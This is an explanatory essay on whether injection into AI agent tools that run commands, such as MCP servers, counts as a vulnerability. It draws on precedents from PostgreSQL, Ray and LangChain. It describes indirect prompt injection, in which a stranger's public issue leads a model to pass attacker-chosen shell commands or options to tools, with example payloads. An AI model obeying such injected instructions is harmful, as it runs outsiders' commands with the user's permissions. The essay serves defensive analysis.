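# Whether injection into tools built to execute commands counts as a vulnerability

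## What does injection mean when a tool exists to run commands?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, some of which run shell commands, execute code or change files on the user's computer. An outsider can plant text that controls what such a tool runs. When a researcher reports a case like this, the maintainer may respond that the tool was built to run commands, and the researcher replies that an outsider chose the command.

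Both statements can be true of one incident, so the disagreement is over how to classify it. Much of the dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to connect to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) counts hundreds of open-source and commercial programs that offer tools over it. In *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, Chi complains that maintainers routinely close injection reports about such programs as "wontfix" (no action planned) on the grounds that the behaviour is by design. Chi writes on a vendor's blog and names none of the closed reports, so "routinely" needs checking against real cases. Other maintainers treat similar reports as bugs, fix the flaws and disclose them publicly.

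Whether a behaviour is labelled a vulnerability has practical consequences. Security teams track what they need to patch using CVE identifiers, each of which refers to a public record of one disclosed vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that assign these identifiers within a defined scope. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for security reports that fall within their published scope. If a maintainer's view that a behaviour is intended prevails, users may have no identifier to look up and the researcher may not be paid.

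In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers count injection bugs as vulnerabilities when they arise from flaws in the specification or the official software development kits. GitHub, as a CVE Numbering Authority, assigns the CVE identifiers. The policy also refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, and it is hard to decide which category a given report belongs in.

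### How outside text reaches a shell

A language model only produces text. To let it act, an application sends it the user's request together with a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured request that makes a program run with the arguments the model chose. If the user asks for a copy of some demo project, the core of the tool call might look like this:

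```json
{ "name": "clone_repo",
  "arguments": { "url": "https://example.com/demo.git" } }
```

The user typed neither line. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the context and the user's prompt.

The call then goes to a tool server, a program that offers tools to an AI application over MCP. Many tool servers run on the user's machine and use the STDIO transport. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how this transport works. The client, the part of the AI application that manages the connection, launches the server as a subprocess and writes each request as one line to the server's standard input. The server runs the matching function and writes the result to its standard output, and the client returns it to the model.

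A local tool server usually runs with the user's own permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client developers to warn users of this and to start servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a process can reach. Without a sandbox, a command the tool runs can open any file the user can open, including saved credentials.

A command may run without a person approving it first. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, describe the approval prompt as dependent on the client's design. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) adds that some implementations do not support codifying such approvals.

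Outside text enters through the results of earlier calls. Suppose the user asks the agent to look into a bug, and the agent fetches a stranger's public issue about it. The client adds the stranger's words to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPGuard* that the model may then fail to tell passive data from active instructions. If the issue contains an instruction and the model follows it, the next tool call carries arguments that the stranger in effect wrote. The client forwards the call like any other, and the server runs it with the user's permissions, even though the stranger never connected to the user's computer or touched the application's code.

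The server cannot easily detect any of this. It receives a well-formed call from the client that launched it, and nothing in the arguments shows whether their wording came from the user's request or from the issue. Syed (2026) writes in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that the server trusts the arguments to come from an authorised application that has vetted them, which is frequently untrue in practice. The connection between model and server may therefore be a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties that do not deserve the same degree of trust. Syed concludes that servers must treat all tool-call arguments as untrusted, which is the general form of the researcher's position. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no standing as a standard.

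### Command, argument and prompt injection

Two older kinds of injection concern the way programs start other programs. A shell is a program that interprets a line of text as commands to run. On Unix systems, a semicolon separates one command from the next. Command injection is a flaw that lets data meant as an argument run as another command. In *CWE-78*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the standard example is a program that looks up a hostname by pasting it into an `nslookup` command. An attacker cannot stop `nslookup` from running, but if the program lets separators through, the attacker can add one to the hostname, followed by a second command.

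Argument injection is a flaw that lets data meant as a value act as an option, which changes what a program does. It doesn't need a command separator such as a semicolon. MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a program that lists a file with `ls -l` and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the filename. This check blocks semicolons but allows `-aR` as a filename. `ls` treats `-aR` as two options, so the user gets a listing of the whole directory and everything beneath it.

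Indirect prompt injection, the newer kind, works on the model through instructions that someone other than the user has placed in content the model reads, such as a web page or an issue. For classification, the difference that matters is where a fix could go. Shells and utilities follow fixed rules about punctuation and dashes, so a developer who knows them can keep data and commands apart. MCP has no such rule for the text in a model's context, and Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

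One incident can involve both kinds of flaw. The prompt injection gets a string into the tool call, and the command injection turns part of that string into a command. Calling the whole chain "injection" leaves it unclear which piece of software has the fault. The NSA runs into a similar difficulty when it warns of vulnerabilities, generally of high severity, where malicious input reaches an execution environment "without appropriate constraints". Everyone can agree on the appropriate constraint for a tool that looks up hostnames, but people disagree about whether there is one for a tool whose purpose is to run anything.

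### One issue, three tools

The answer depends a good deal on what the tool promised. The disputed tools fall into three kinds:

| Kind of tool | What it promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-purpose tool | One operation, for which it runs a command internally | `clone_repo(url)`, which copies a code repository |
| Restricted command tool | To run commands or touch files within a stated limit, such as an allowlist or a permitted directory | `run_git(cmd)`, which runs the version-control program git and nothing else |
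| Unrestricted command tool | To run whatever command or code it receives | `run_command(cmd)` |

Suppose a stranger wants to run `echo hello` on a user's machine. The command harmlessly prints one word, but it stands for any command the stranger might choose. The stranger writes a public issue, and an agent reads it.

**The fixed-purpose tool.** Chi gives an example of a careless `clone_repo`, which in shortened form builds its command by joining two strings:

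```python
def clone_repo(url):
    return os.popen("git clone " + url).read()
```

According to the issue, anyone who wants to reproduce the bug must clone `https://example.com/demo.git; echo hello`. The model copies this into the `url` argument. `os.popen` passes the joined line to a shell, which runs `git clone` on the address and then runs `echo hello`, whether or not the cloning worked.

The tool has gone beyond its stated purpose. Its name, description and only argument all concern the address of a repository, and a user who agreed to a cloning tool did not agree to a second command. The flaw would also exist without any AI, since a person who pasted the same string into a web form in front of this function would get the same result. Wang and colleagues describe real MCP servers that join model-written arguments directly into calls such as `os.system` in this way. The maintainer's defence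 is weak here because the tool was never meant to run arbitrary commands.

The repair is short:

```python
subprocess.run(["git", "clone", url])
```

This version passes the arguments as a list and doesn't use a shell. Git receives the whole string, including the semicolon, as a single address, so `echo` never runs. Git finds no repository at that address and stops with an error. MITRE recommends passing arguments this way wherever a programming language supports it.

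The list does not stop argument injection. If the model supplies `--help` as the address, git opens its manual and clones nothing. That is harmless, but other options can do worse. MITRE lists a dependency manager written in Python that avoided command injection in its git commands but still accepted values beginning with a dash, potentially allowing code execution. A developer can prevent this by placing `--` before the address, which tells git that no more options follow. Chi also recommends accepting only addresses that match a strict pattern, which would exclude values that start with a dash.

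After both repairs, the stranger can still talk the model into cloning a repository the stranger chose. The tool then performs the single operation it is meant to perform, but at an outsider's request. Calling this a flaw in `clone_repo` therefore requires a different argument from the one about semicolons.

Suppose `run_git` is meant to run only git commands. It checks whether its input begins with "git" and then passes the input to a shell. The issue now contains a request for the agent to run `git status; echo hello`. If the agent sends that text to `run_git`, it passes the check and the shell runs both commands.

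The input went past a limit stated in the tool's documentation, though the maintainer can say with some justification that this tool exists to run commands. Users may have chosen it over a general one, or allowed it to run without confirmation, because of that limit. File tools exist to read files, but they raise the same issue when a developer confines them to a permitted directory and an input makes them read a file outside it.

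Passing the arguments as a list fixes part of the problem. If the tool splits the text at the spaces and starts git directly, git receives a subcommand called `status;`, which does not exist, and `echo` does not run. However, the caller of `run_git` still controls every subcommand and option of git, and git can itself start other programs, such as hooks and text pagers. The `--` marker does not help, because the tool is meant to accept options. Whether running a command through one of those features breaks the developer's promise depends on whether the promise was that the tool itself starts only git or that it does only version control. A developer who writes "git only" in the documentation may not have decided which.

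**The unrestricted command tool.** A minimal `run_command` looks like this:

```python
def run_command(cmd):
    return subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True,
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

In the issue, a stranger asks the agent to run `echo hello`, and the model passes that command to the tool. The stranger doesn't need a semicolon or a disguised option, because running commands is what the tool was built to do. The problem is that the command came from someone who shouldn't be able to use the tool.

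The fix that worked for `clone_repo` does not help here. If a developer removes the shell and passes `["echo", "hello"]` as a list, the tool still prints `hello`. Filtering out semicolons would not help either, because the model can make two calls instead of one, and the filter would break the tool for users who want to combine commands.

Input validation doesn't solve the problem either. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but the schema for `run_command` only requires a string, so every command passes. Syed's rule that servers must distrust every argument is equally hard to apply, because a server that followed it literally would have to refuse every command or ask a person to approve each one. Most of the measures that do limit the damage are outside the function: a confirmation prompt in the client, a sandbox around the server, or a decision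 not to give this tool to an agent that reads untrusted text. A maintainer can agree that all of these are wise and still deny that `run_command` contains a bug.

The researcher can reply by citing MITRE's catalogue, which counts a second variant of command injection, in which a program accepts an entire command from outside and passes it to the operating system. This closely describes `run_command`. But MITRE says the programmer in that variant didn't mean to let "any untrusted party" supply the command and failed to foresee how an attacker could. The author of `run_command` intended the model to supply it. So the entry fits only if a model that has just read a stranger's text counts as an untrusted party, or as what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it.

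## Who is the attacker when the model writes the command?

Maintainers and researchers agree that when an agent reads the stranger's issue and calls `run_command`, the command runs with the user's permissions. They disagree about who gave the command, and therefore about whether anyone gained access.

Five parties can influence the call. The table shows what each can do on the user's own computer before the call, assuming a local tool server and no sandbox.

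| Party | What this party can already do on the machine |
|---|---|
| The user | Run any command their account allows |
| The model | Nothing directly; it writes tool calls, and the application carries them out |
| The AI application | Act with the user's permissions, start tool servers, and forward or hold back each call |
| The author of the tool server | Run any code with the user's permissions, once the user has installed and started the server |
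| The author of the content the model reads | Nothing; this person can only put text where an agent may find it |

The last two are the possible outsiders. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) treat them as separate types of adversary in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A content-injection attacker can write support tickets, emails, calendar events or pull requests but cannot interact with the agent directly or change its configuration. A supply-chain attacker publishes a tool server, or alters one that people already trust, and their code runs on the user's machine as soon as the server starts.

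Companies often add a sixth party, the operator, which is the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, rank the parties by authority and place the operator directly below the human user. They also point out that a tool can hold two positions at once. An agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and the same inbox delivers strangers' instructions to the model. The content author is easy to overlook because the stranger's words arrive as the result of a call the user allowed.

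### The user could have typed it

A maintainer of `run_command` can argue that the server gives its caller no new access. The server takes calls only from the client that started it, and the user started that client. Every command runs under the user's account, so the user could type the same command in a terminal. By this argument, a report that the tool runs arbitrary commands only describes its intended function.

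The maintainer of mcp-server-for-powershell, a tool server that runs commands in Microsoft's PowerShell, says in the project's security policy that running system commands is "a feature, not a bug" and that a destructive command from the model is a limitation of the model. The maintainer does accept reports of escapes from a restricted mode, internal flaws that make the shell run something other than what the model requested, and network-exposed servers that let clients connect without authentication.

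OpenClaw is an AI assistant that takes instructions through chat messages and can run shell commands. Under its *Security trust model*, the maintainers close findings without action if the attack chain consists only of prompt injection and does not also bypass a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which the maintainers call intentional for a single trusted operator.

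Security teams used this argument long before AI agents existed. Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, has a series on his Microsoft blog about vulnerability reports in which the attacker must already have the access the attack supposedly gains. The series takes its title from a line in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about an airtight hatchway, which here stands for a security boundary. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025) sums up the argument by saying that a vulnerability has to take someone from outside the hatchway to the inside.

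In Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), Chen describes a report that a component he calls Xyz could execute arbitrary command lines. The attack began with the victim double-clicking a malicious program. When asked, the finder did not know what an attacker could do with Xyz that they couldn't do without it. Chen argues that an attacker who can get the victim to run a program doesn't need Xyz, because the program can do the harm itself. The command also ran with its caller's privileges, so no one gained a higher level of access.

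Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do* describes another report with a missing step. The attack requires planting a malicious library in a Windows system directory, where only an administrator can write. The finder argued that this is easy because nearly all malware gains administrator rights early on. Chen replies that such an attacker has already won, and that the finder is blaming a component for something "it had no control over". The maintainer of a command tool can give much the same reply to a report that assumes from the start that the attacker controls the model.

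### A stranger wrote it

Researchers can accept Chen's question and answer it. In the reports he rejects, the attacker has already tricked the victim into running a program or holds administrator rights. Neither is true of someone who posts a public issue. That person could only post text on a website until the agent read the issue and ran their command on someone else's computer. The maintainer is right that the call came from the user's account, but a stranger chose the command, and the user may never have seen it.

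One of Chen's own cases closely resembles `run_command`. His 2016 essay is about EPAL, a Windows 2000 tool that runs a program with high privileges but under the identity of an ordinary user. In his example, an employee asks for a new customer record, and a service with database administrator rights uses EPAL to run the program that adds it. A finder had discovered that a crafted command line crashed EPAL, and hoped to use the crash to run code. Chen points out that anyone who controls EPAL's command line doesn't need the crash, because they can make EPAL run the program they want by naming it.

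Chen writes that the real vulnerability is that the service is "blindly executing an untrusted command line provided by Bob". In the AI case, `run_command` corresponds to EPAL, the AI application to the service, and the person who wrote the issue to Bob. By Chen's reasoning, the maintainer is right that the command tool has no bug, and the researcher is right that the system has one. Chen returned to the idea in July 2026 with the example of a film hero who sneaks behind enemy lines to switch off the shields, where the flaw is in whatever should have guarded the switch and not in the shields themselves.

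### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

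One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler had a licence to do so. The operating system therefore allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy asks who is to blame and finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the compiler's debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files. He attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given write. His remedy is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries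 the permission to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such capability to pass to the compiler.

An agent with `run_command` resembles the compiler in that it holds the user's permissions but runs a command supplied by a stranger who has none. Surapani and colleagues similarly describe prompt injection as untrusted content that gains the human user's authority.

The term "confused deputy" fits imperfectly, and maintainers can use that in their argument. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that uses permissions its authenticated user lacks, as when an employee without access to the salary database gets the figures by asking an agent that has it. A local command tool runs with exactly the user's permissions, so by this definition it is not a confused deputy. But the definition assumes that the authenticated user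 gives the order. If the author of the issue gives it, the mismatch that Hardy described returns. *Silent Egress* (2026) draws a different distinction, in which the confusion in older cases was over which party the program served, whereas here it is over what the user wanted. An agent cannot reliably tell the user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page.

### Access before and after

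Both sides are arguing about a change in access, so both can use the same test. The first step is to name the suspected attacker, and the second is to determine what the incident let that person do on the machine that they couldn't do before.

Someone who asks an agent to run a harmful command on their own computer gains no access, because they could have run it themselves. Chen mentions a report about a script that deletes all of a user's files, and jokes that it "unlocks the user's full file deletion potential". A user who slips a second command past `run_git` on their own laptop also gains no access, since they already have the terminal. People can gain access when the agent they instruct has more access than they do. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority over tools. A hostile member of a shared chat therefore does gain access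 under the test, although the maintainers do not support that arrangement and close reports that assume it.

Whether injection gives the author of a malicious tool server anything new depends on where the server runs. A local server gets the user's permissions when the user starts it, so a later injection adds nothing, a view that Model Context Protocol's maintainers share in their written trust model. The harm is real, but it happened at installation. A remote server's author starts with no code on the user's machine, so being able to run code there is clearly a gain. Errico and colleagues cite mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. Its flaw, CVE-2025-6514, let the operator of a malicious remote server run code on the user's computer when mcp-remote connected to that server.

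A malicious document gives an attacker the largest change in ability, from posting text to running commands as the user, but only if an outsider can write to what the agent reads. *ACaM* (2026) presents an automated search for vulnerabilities in agents. Its largest source of false alarms was agents reading internal files, which the tool treated as routes for indirect prompt injection. Under the study's threat model, developers controlled almost all of these files and no outsider could write to them. A report that shows a model obeying a text file does not identify an attacker unless it also shows how an outsider could change the file.

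How much an attacker gains also depends on the tool. Someone who writes an issue can use the repaired `clone_repo` to make the user's machine copy a repository they chose, but can use `run_command` to do anything the user can.

A compromised remote client is the hardest of the four to judge. Suppose a company runs a tool server and an attacker takes over an employee's computer that has permission to use it. If the server offers `run_command`, the client could already run any command on the server's machine, so the breach was the takeover of the client, and the tool call adds nothing to it. If the server offers only the careless `clone_repo`, the flaw in the tool matters, because the client could previously only clone repositories and the attacker can now use a semicolon to run any command. A server that requires no authentication is worse, because everyone who can reach it over the network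 counts as a client. This is why the mcp-server-for-powershell maintainer can call command execution a feature and still accept reports of unauthenticated access.

### Whose defect is it?

The test can establish that a stranger gained access without showing which piece of software to fix. For the careless `clone_repo`, the server needs fixing, whatever the model did. For `run_command`, the fix could belong in any of three pieces of software, and each has a defender ready to blame another.

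The mcp-server-for-powershell maintainer blames the model. This is partly reasonable, since the model turned a stranger's text into a command. But an application that relies on the model to refuse is using it as a security control, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues against doing so. In its threat model, the attacker "controls content, not code", and the tools and the software that runs the agent are trusted, but the model is not. The decisive moment comes after the model writes its tool call, when the application either checks the call or carries it out.

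Mellafe Zuvic examined three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal process accepted a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through a separate checking program, which compared the account with a list the operator had written in advance and refused the call.

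That evidence suggests the defect is in the application, but Mellafe Zuvic claims no CVE. The paper treats the missing checks as a documented design choice that leaves them to the integrator, the developer who connects the framework to real tools. Responsibility thus shifts again, from the framework's publisher to the integrator. A list of approved accounts is also much easier to write than a list of approved shell commands. Errico and colleagues allow for cases in which no component is defective and an agent issues well-formed calls, follows the available policies and still causes harm while "working as designed".

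### Delivery mechanism or vulnerability

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter who wants programmes to pay for the right thing, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) that prompt injection is usually a delivery mechanism. He estimates, from experience rather than a count, that around 95% of the time the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do once the injection has worked.

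Thacker's examples all involve an assistant that summarises a user's email and an attacker who sends a message containing instructions. In one, the assistant's summary includes an image whose web address contains private text, and the user's browser sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. In another, the assistant emails the summary to the attacker. In the third, it puts the summary into a web request. The injection is nearly the same each time, but the fixes differ: blocking images from unknown sites, having the user approve outgoing mail, or letting the assistant fetch only addresses the user supplied. He complains that programme managers see "prompt injection" in several such reports and close them as duplicates. He advises researchers to name the specific failure, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

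Thacker makes an exception for cases like an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts, where he would call the prompt injection itself a vulnerability. An attacker who can write to the logs may cause the analyst to ignore a real intrusion. Removing a capability does not help, because the harm is a wrong judgement and the analyst's whole job is to judge. A person could review every log entry, but then the AI analyst would serve no purpose.

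Two weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker's input to a website becomes part of a database command. David C explains that developers can stop this at its root with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. He therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have repaired its compiler with capabilities, but he knows of no corresponding repair for a model.

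Later work gives his pessimism some support. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to detect injected text scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. These scores were for attacks that manipulated the context and avoided telltale phrases such as "ignore all instructions". The result concerns detectors and does not rule out safeguards outside the model.

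David C and Thacker use the word "vulnerability" differently. David C considers prompt injection a class of vulnerability that developers must manage even though they cannot remove it, while Thacker thinks calling it a vulnerability usually distracts from the bug they can remove. Both would limit what the model can do, and neither thinks instructions to the model are enough. David C says the worst outcome of an injection is whatever would follow from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools", which is the "after" half of the access test.

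Both run into trouble with `run_command`. On Thacker's account the flaw is what the model is allowed to do, and here it is allowed to run any command. His email assistants are still useful after the repair, but a command tool that cannot run commands is useless. The user approval he suggests for outgoing mail can also be applied to commands. It is more burdensome here, because an agent working on a programming task may run a long series of commands and the user wanted it to proceed alone. That makes the tool similar to his log-reading analyst, though not entirely, because a sandbox can limit what a bad command reaches and nothing comparable limits a bad judgement about a log.

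David C endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Someone who files a public issue has no right to run commands on the user's machine, so an agent reading the issue would lose access to `run_command`. This would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from reproducing the bug that the issue describes. The Record, a news site, noted that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

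Both accounts place the fault in the combination of a powerful tool, a model that reads strangers' text, and no approval step or sandbox between them. Neither finds a bug in the code of `run_command`. A developer who publishes only the command tool can fairly say that someone else built that combination, but a company that ships the model's instructions, the issue reader and the shell as one product can blame only the user who switched it on. OpenClaw's maintainers come close to this position. They tell operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to design for limited damage, and they leave them to turn on the approval prompts.

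## How were such disputes settled before AI agents?

Other software ran commands on request long before AI agents did, and researchers reported that as a flaw too. The makers of the database PostgreSQL and the computing framework Ray both replied that the feature was meant to run commands. A third set of reports, against LangChain in 2023, predated MCP but already involved a model writing the code.

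### PostgreSQL: the superuser's command

PostgreSQL's `COPY` command moves data between a table and a file. Since version 9.3, `COPY ... FROM PROGRAM` has also let a user run an operating-system command and load its output into a table. The command runs under the database server's account. Only superusers, who are the database's administrators, and members of the `pg_execute_server_program` role can use the feature.

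In 2019 the security company Trustwave presented this feature as a vulnerability. Hagander's *When a vulnerability is not a vulnerability* quotes Trustwave's main claim that the feature leaves no separation of privilege between a database superuser and the server's operating-system account. MITRE published the CVE record on 1 April 2019.

The project's security team replied three days later in PostgreSQL's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019). The team agreed that no such separation exists and said none was ever intended. A superuser can act as the server's account, which is why PostgreSQL does not allow the server to run as root, the Unix account with full privileges. The feature only added a command "within the same security boundaries that already existed". The team believed someone had filed the CVE in error and advised users never to give superuser access to remote or untrusted people.

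This is Chen's airtight hatchway argument. It holds up well under the access test because the supposed attacker is a superuser, who could already run commands as the server's account by other means.

The project's documentation was less clear than its reply. In *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM*, a thread on the project's mailing list, Lane and Katz (2019) discussed how to respond. Lane recalled "plenty of scattered warnings about unsafe things" but could not remember anywhere the documentation set out the security model. The rule about who could run the command was explicit, but readers had to infer that a superuser and the server's account were equivalent.

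MITRE's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) is still public. It now carries the disputed tag, meaning that a party contests the record, and a note that third parties consider the feature to work as intended. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2019-9193*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that the description has changed in one respect. The original named `pg_read_server_files`, a role that does not let its members run commands.

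Red Hat, which distributes PostgreSQL with its Linux products, closed its own entry as not a bug, but other people still had to deal with the CVE identifier. Rajwade, in *BUG #15731*, told the PostgreSQL developers that a commercial scanner had rated the issue 9.8 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) now lists a score of 7.2 and a 91.7% rating on EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. These numbers don't settle the dispute, because an intruder who has stolen a superuser's password would find the feature useful whether or not it contains a bug.

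### Ray: anyone who can reach the port

The company Anyscale maintains Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster of computers. Ray's job submission interface accepts code over the network and runs it. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could connect to the interface could run code on the cluster.

The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing authentication and two other problems, and MITRE published the record on 28 November 2023. Anyscale responded two days later in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had already fixed four of the five issues recently reported by researchers, but called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities because Ray is designed to provide remote code execution "as-a-service". One of the four let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard. Anyscale called this clearly a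 bug, but pointed out that anyone able to send the request could already have used Ray to run the same code.

The fifth was the lack of authentication, which Anyscale considered "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company had not added authentication because it feared that users would trust the feature too much and neglect to secure their networks. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised authentication in a future release.

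Its defence depended on where people ran Ray. In Ray's *Security*, the maintainers require a controlled network and trusted code, and warn that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". Many operators did not run Ray on a controlled network. Oligo, a security company, found that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters, some of them for at least seven months. It named the problem ShadowRay and said hundreds of companies had been exposed. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets.

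VentureBeat linked the attacks to the dispute, reporting that a disputed flaw does not appear in scans and so becomes a "shadow vulnerability". The flaw's absence from scans may have prolonged the campaign, but it cannot explain how the campaign began, because the first attacks came about two months before the record existed.

Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that checks for open ports. It said clusters on its own hosting service were unaffected because they had authentication enabled. That explanation fits poorly with its earlier worry that authentication might offer only a facade of security.

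A second campaign followed in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* describes attackers installing cryptocurrency miners on exposed clusters. BeyondMachines reports that researchers found more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The figure is second-hand and counts exposed servers, not compromised ones, but it suggests the documentation's warning was not keeping clusters off the internet.

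Anyscale changed the product in stages:

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 | Operators can require a token, a shared secret that every client must present |
| October 2026, Ray 2.59 | Ray requires a token by default when a script starts a new local cluster |
| Ray 2.61 | The default extends to every cluster, including remote ones |

In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, written for Anyscale, Saglam (2025) called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security. VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, describes the decision to leave it off in Ray 2.52.0 as an insecure default, under a separate identifier, CVE-2025-34351. The date for Ray 2.59 comes from pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*. According to Ray's documentation, the wider default starts in 2.61, but PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists 2.60.1 as the current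 release, so operators of remote clusters on that version still have to turn authentication on themselves.

The original record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), remains disputed. It gives the vendor's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. In December 2025 MITRE added that customers can now choose token authentication. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has attached a severity score of 9.8 to the record.

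### The Ray flaw that Anyscale accepted

While the first record stayed in dispute, Anyscale accepted another flaw involving the same interface. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray deliberately executes the code people submit, but was also meant to block submissions from web pages by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser. Researchers found that a page could bypass this check and also make the browser treat the attacker's site and the developer's local Ray service as the same site. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious page, the page could then run shell commands on that laptop.

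Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. Saglam calls the listing accurate.

In both Ray cases the interface ran the code it received, as it was built to do. In the first, Anyscale could blame an operator who had left a port open to the internet. In the second, the author of a web page could attack a developer who ran Ray only on a single laptop, because Ray's own check, which was supposed to keep that person out, failed.

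### LangChain: the model writes the code

Early versions of the LangChain framework included components called chains, some of which answered questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. CVE-2023-29374, published in April 2023, concerns `LLMMathChain`, a chain for solving maths problems. According to the record, versions through 0.0.131 allowed prompt injection attacks to execute arbitrary code through Python's `exec` function. A user could enter a request for some other program instead of a maths problem, and the chain would run whatever code the model wrote.

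CVE-2023-36258 followed in July. It concerns `PALChain`, which had a model turn a word problem into a short program. According to the entry, an attacker could execute arbitrary code in versions before 0.0.236 because the Python code could include calls such as `os.system`, `exec` or `eval`.

LangChain's developers responded by rebuilding `LLMMathChain` around a library that evaluates numerical expressions, so it no longer needed to run general Python. `PALChain` did need it, so they added a check that rejected dangerous code. In July 2023 they also began moving selected chains, including `PALChain`, into a separate package called `langchain_experimental`, with the stated aim of making the main package leaner and safer. A later record, CVE-2023-44467, describes a way around the check through Python's `__import__` function. The record places the flaw in `langchain_experimental` and lists the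 affected versions as LangChain before 0.0.306.

### What each side can claim

The three cases differ on the points that matter most in today's dispute:

| | PostgreSQL | Ray, missing authentication | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the person who gained already privileged? | Yes, as a superuser or a member of an authorised role | No, the attackers were strangers who found an open port | No, if the application took questions from the public; yes, if developers ran it for themselves |
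| Did actual use match the documented conditions? | Yes, in the case reported | Often not, since many clusters were open to the internet | The components promised answers to maths problems, but could run any code |
| Did the maker change the product while denying a flaw? | No, it denied the flaw and kept the feature | Yes, over almost three years | It changed and moved the components, treating the risk as real |

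The best precedent for maintainers of command tools is a PostgreSQL feature that runs commands by design. An administrator decides who may use it, and PostgreSQL's developers left it unchanged. But the comparison is weaker for local tool servers because it is less clear who chose the command. PostgreSQL receives it from a known account that an administrator has authorized to run commands. A local tool server also acts for a known account, the user's, but the wording of the command may have come from an issue filed by a stranger.

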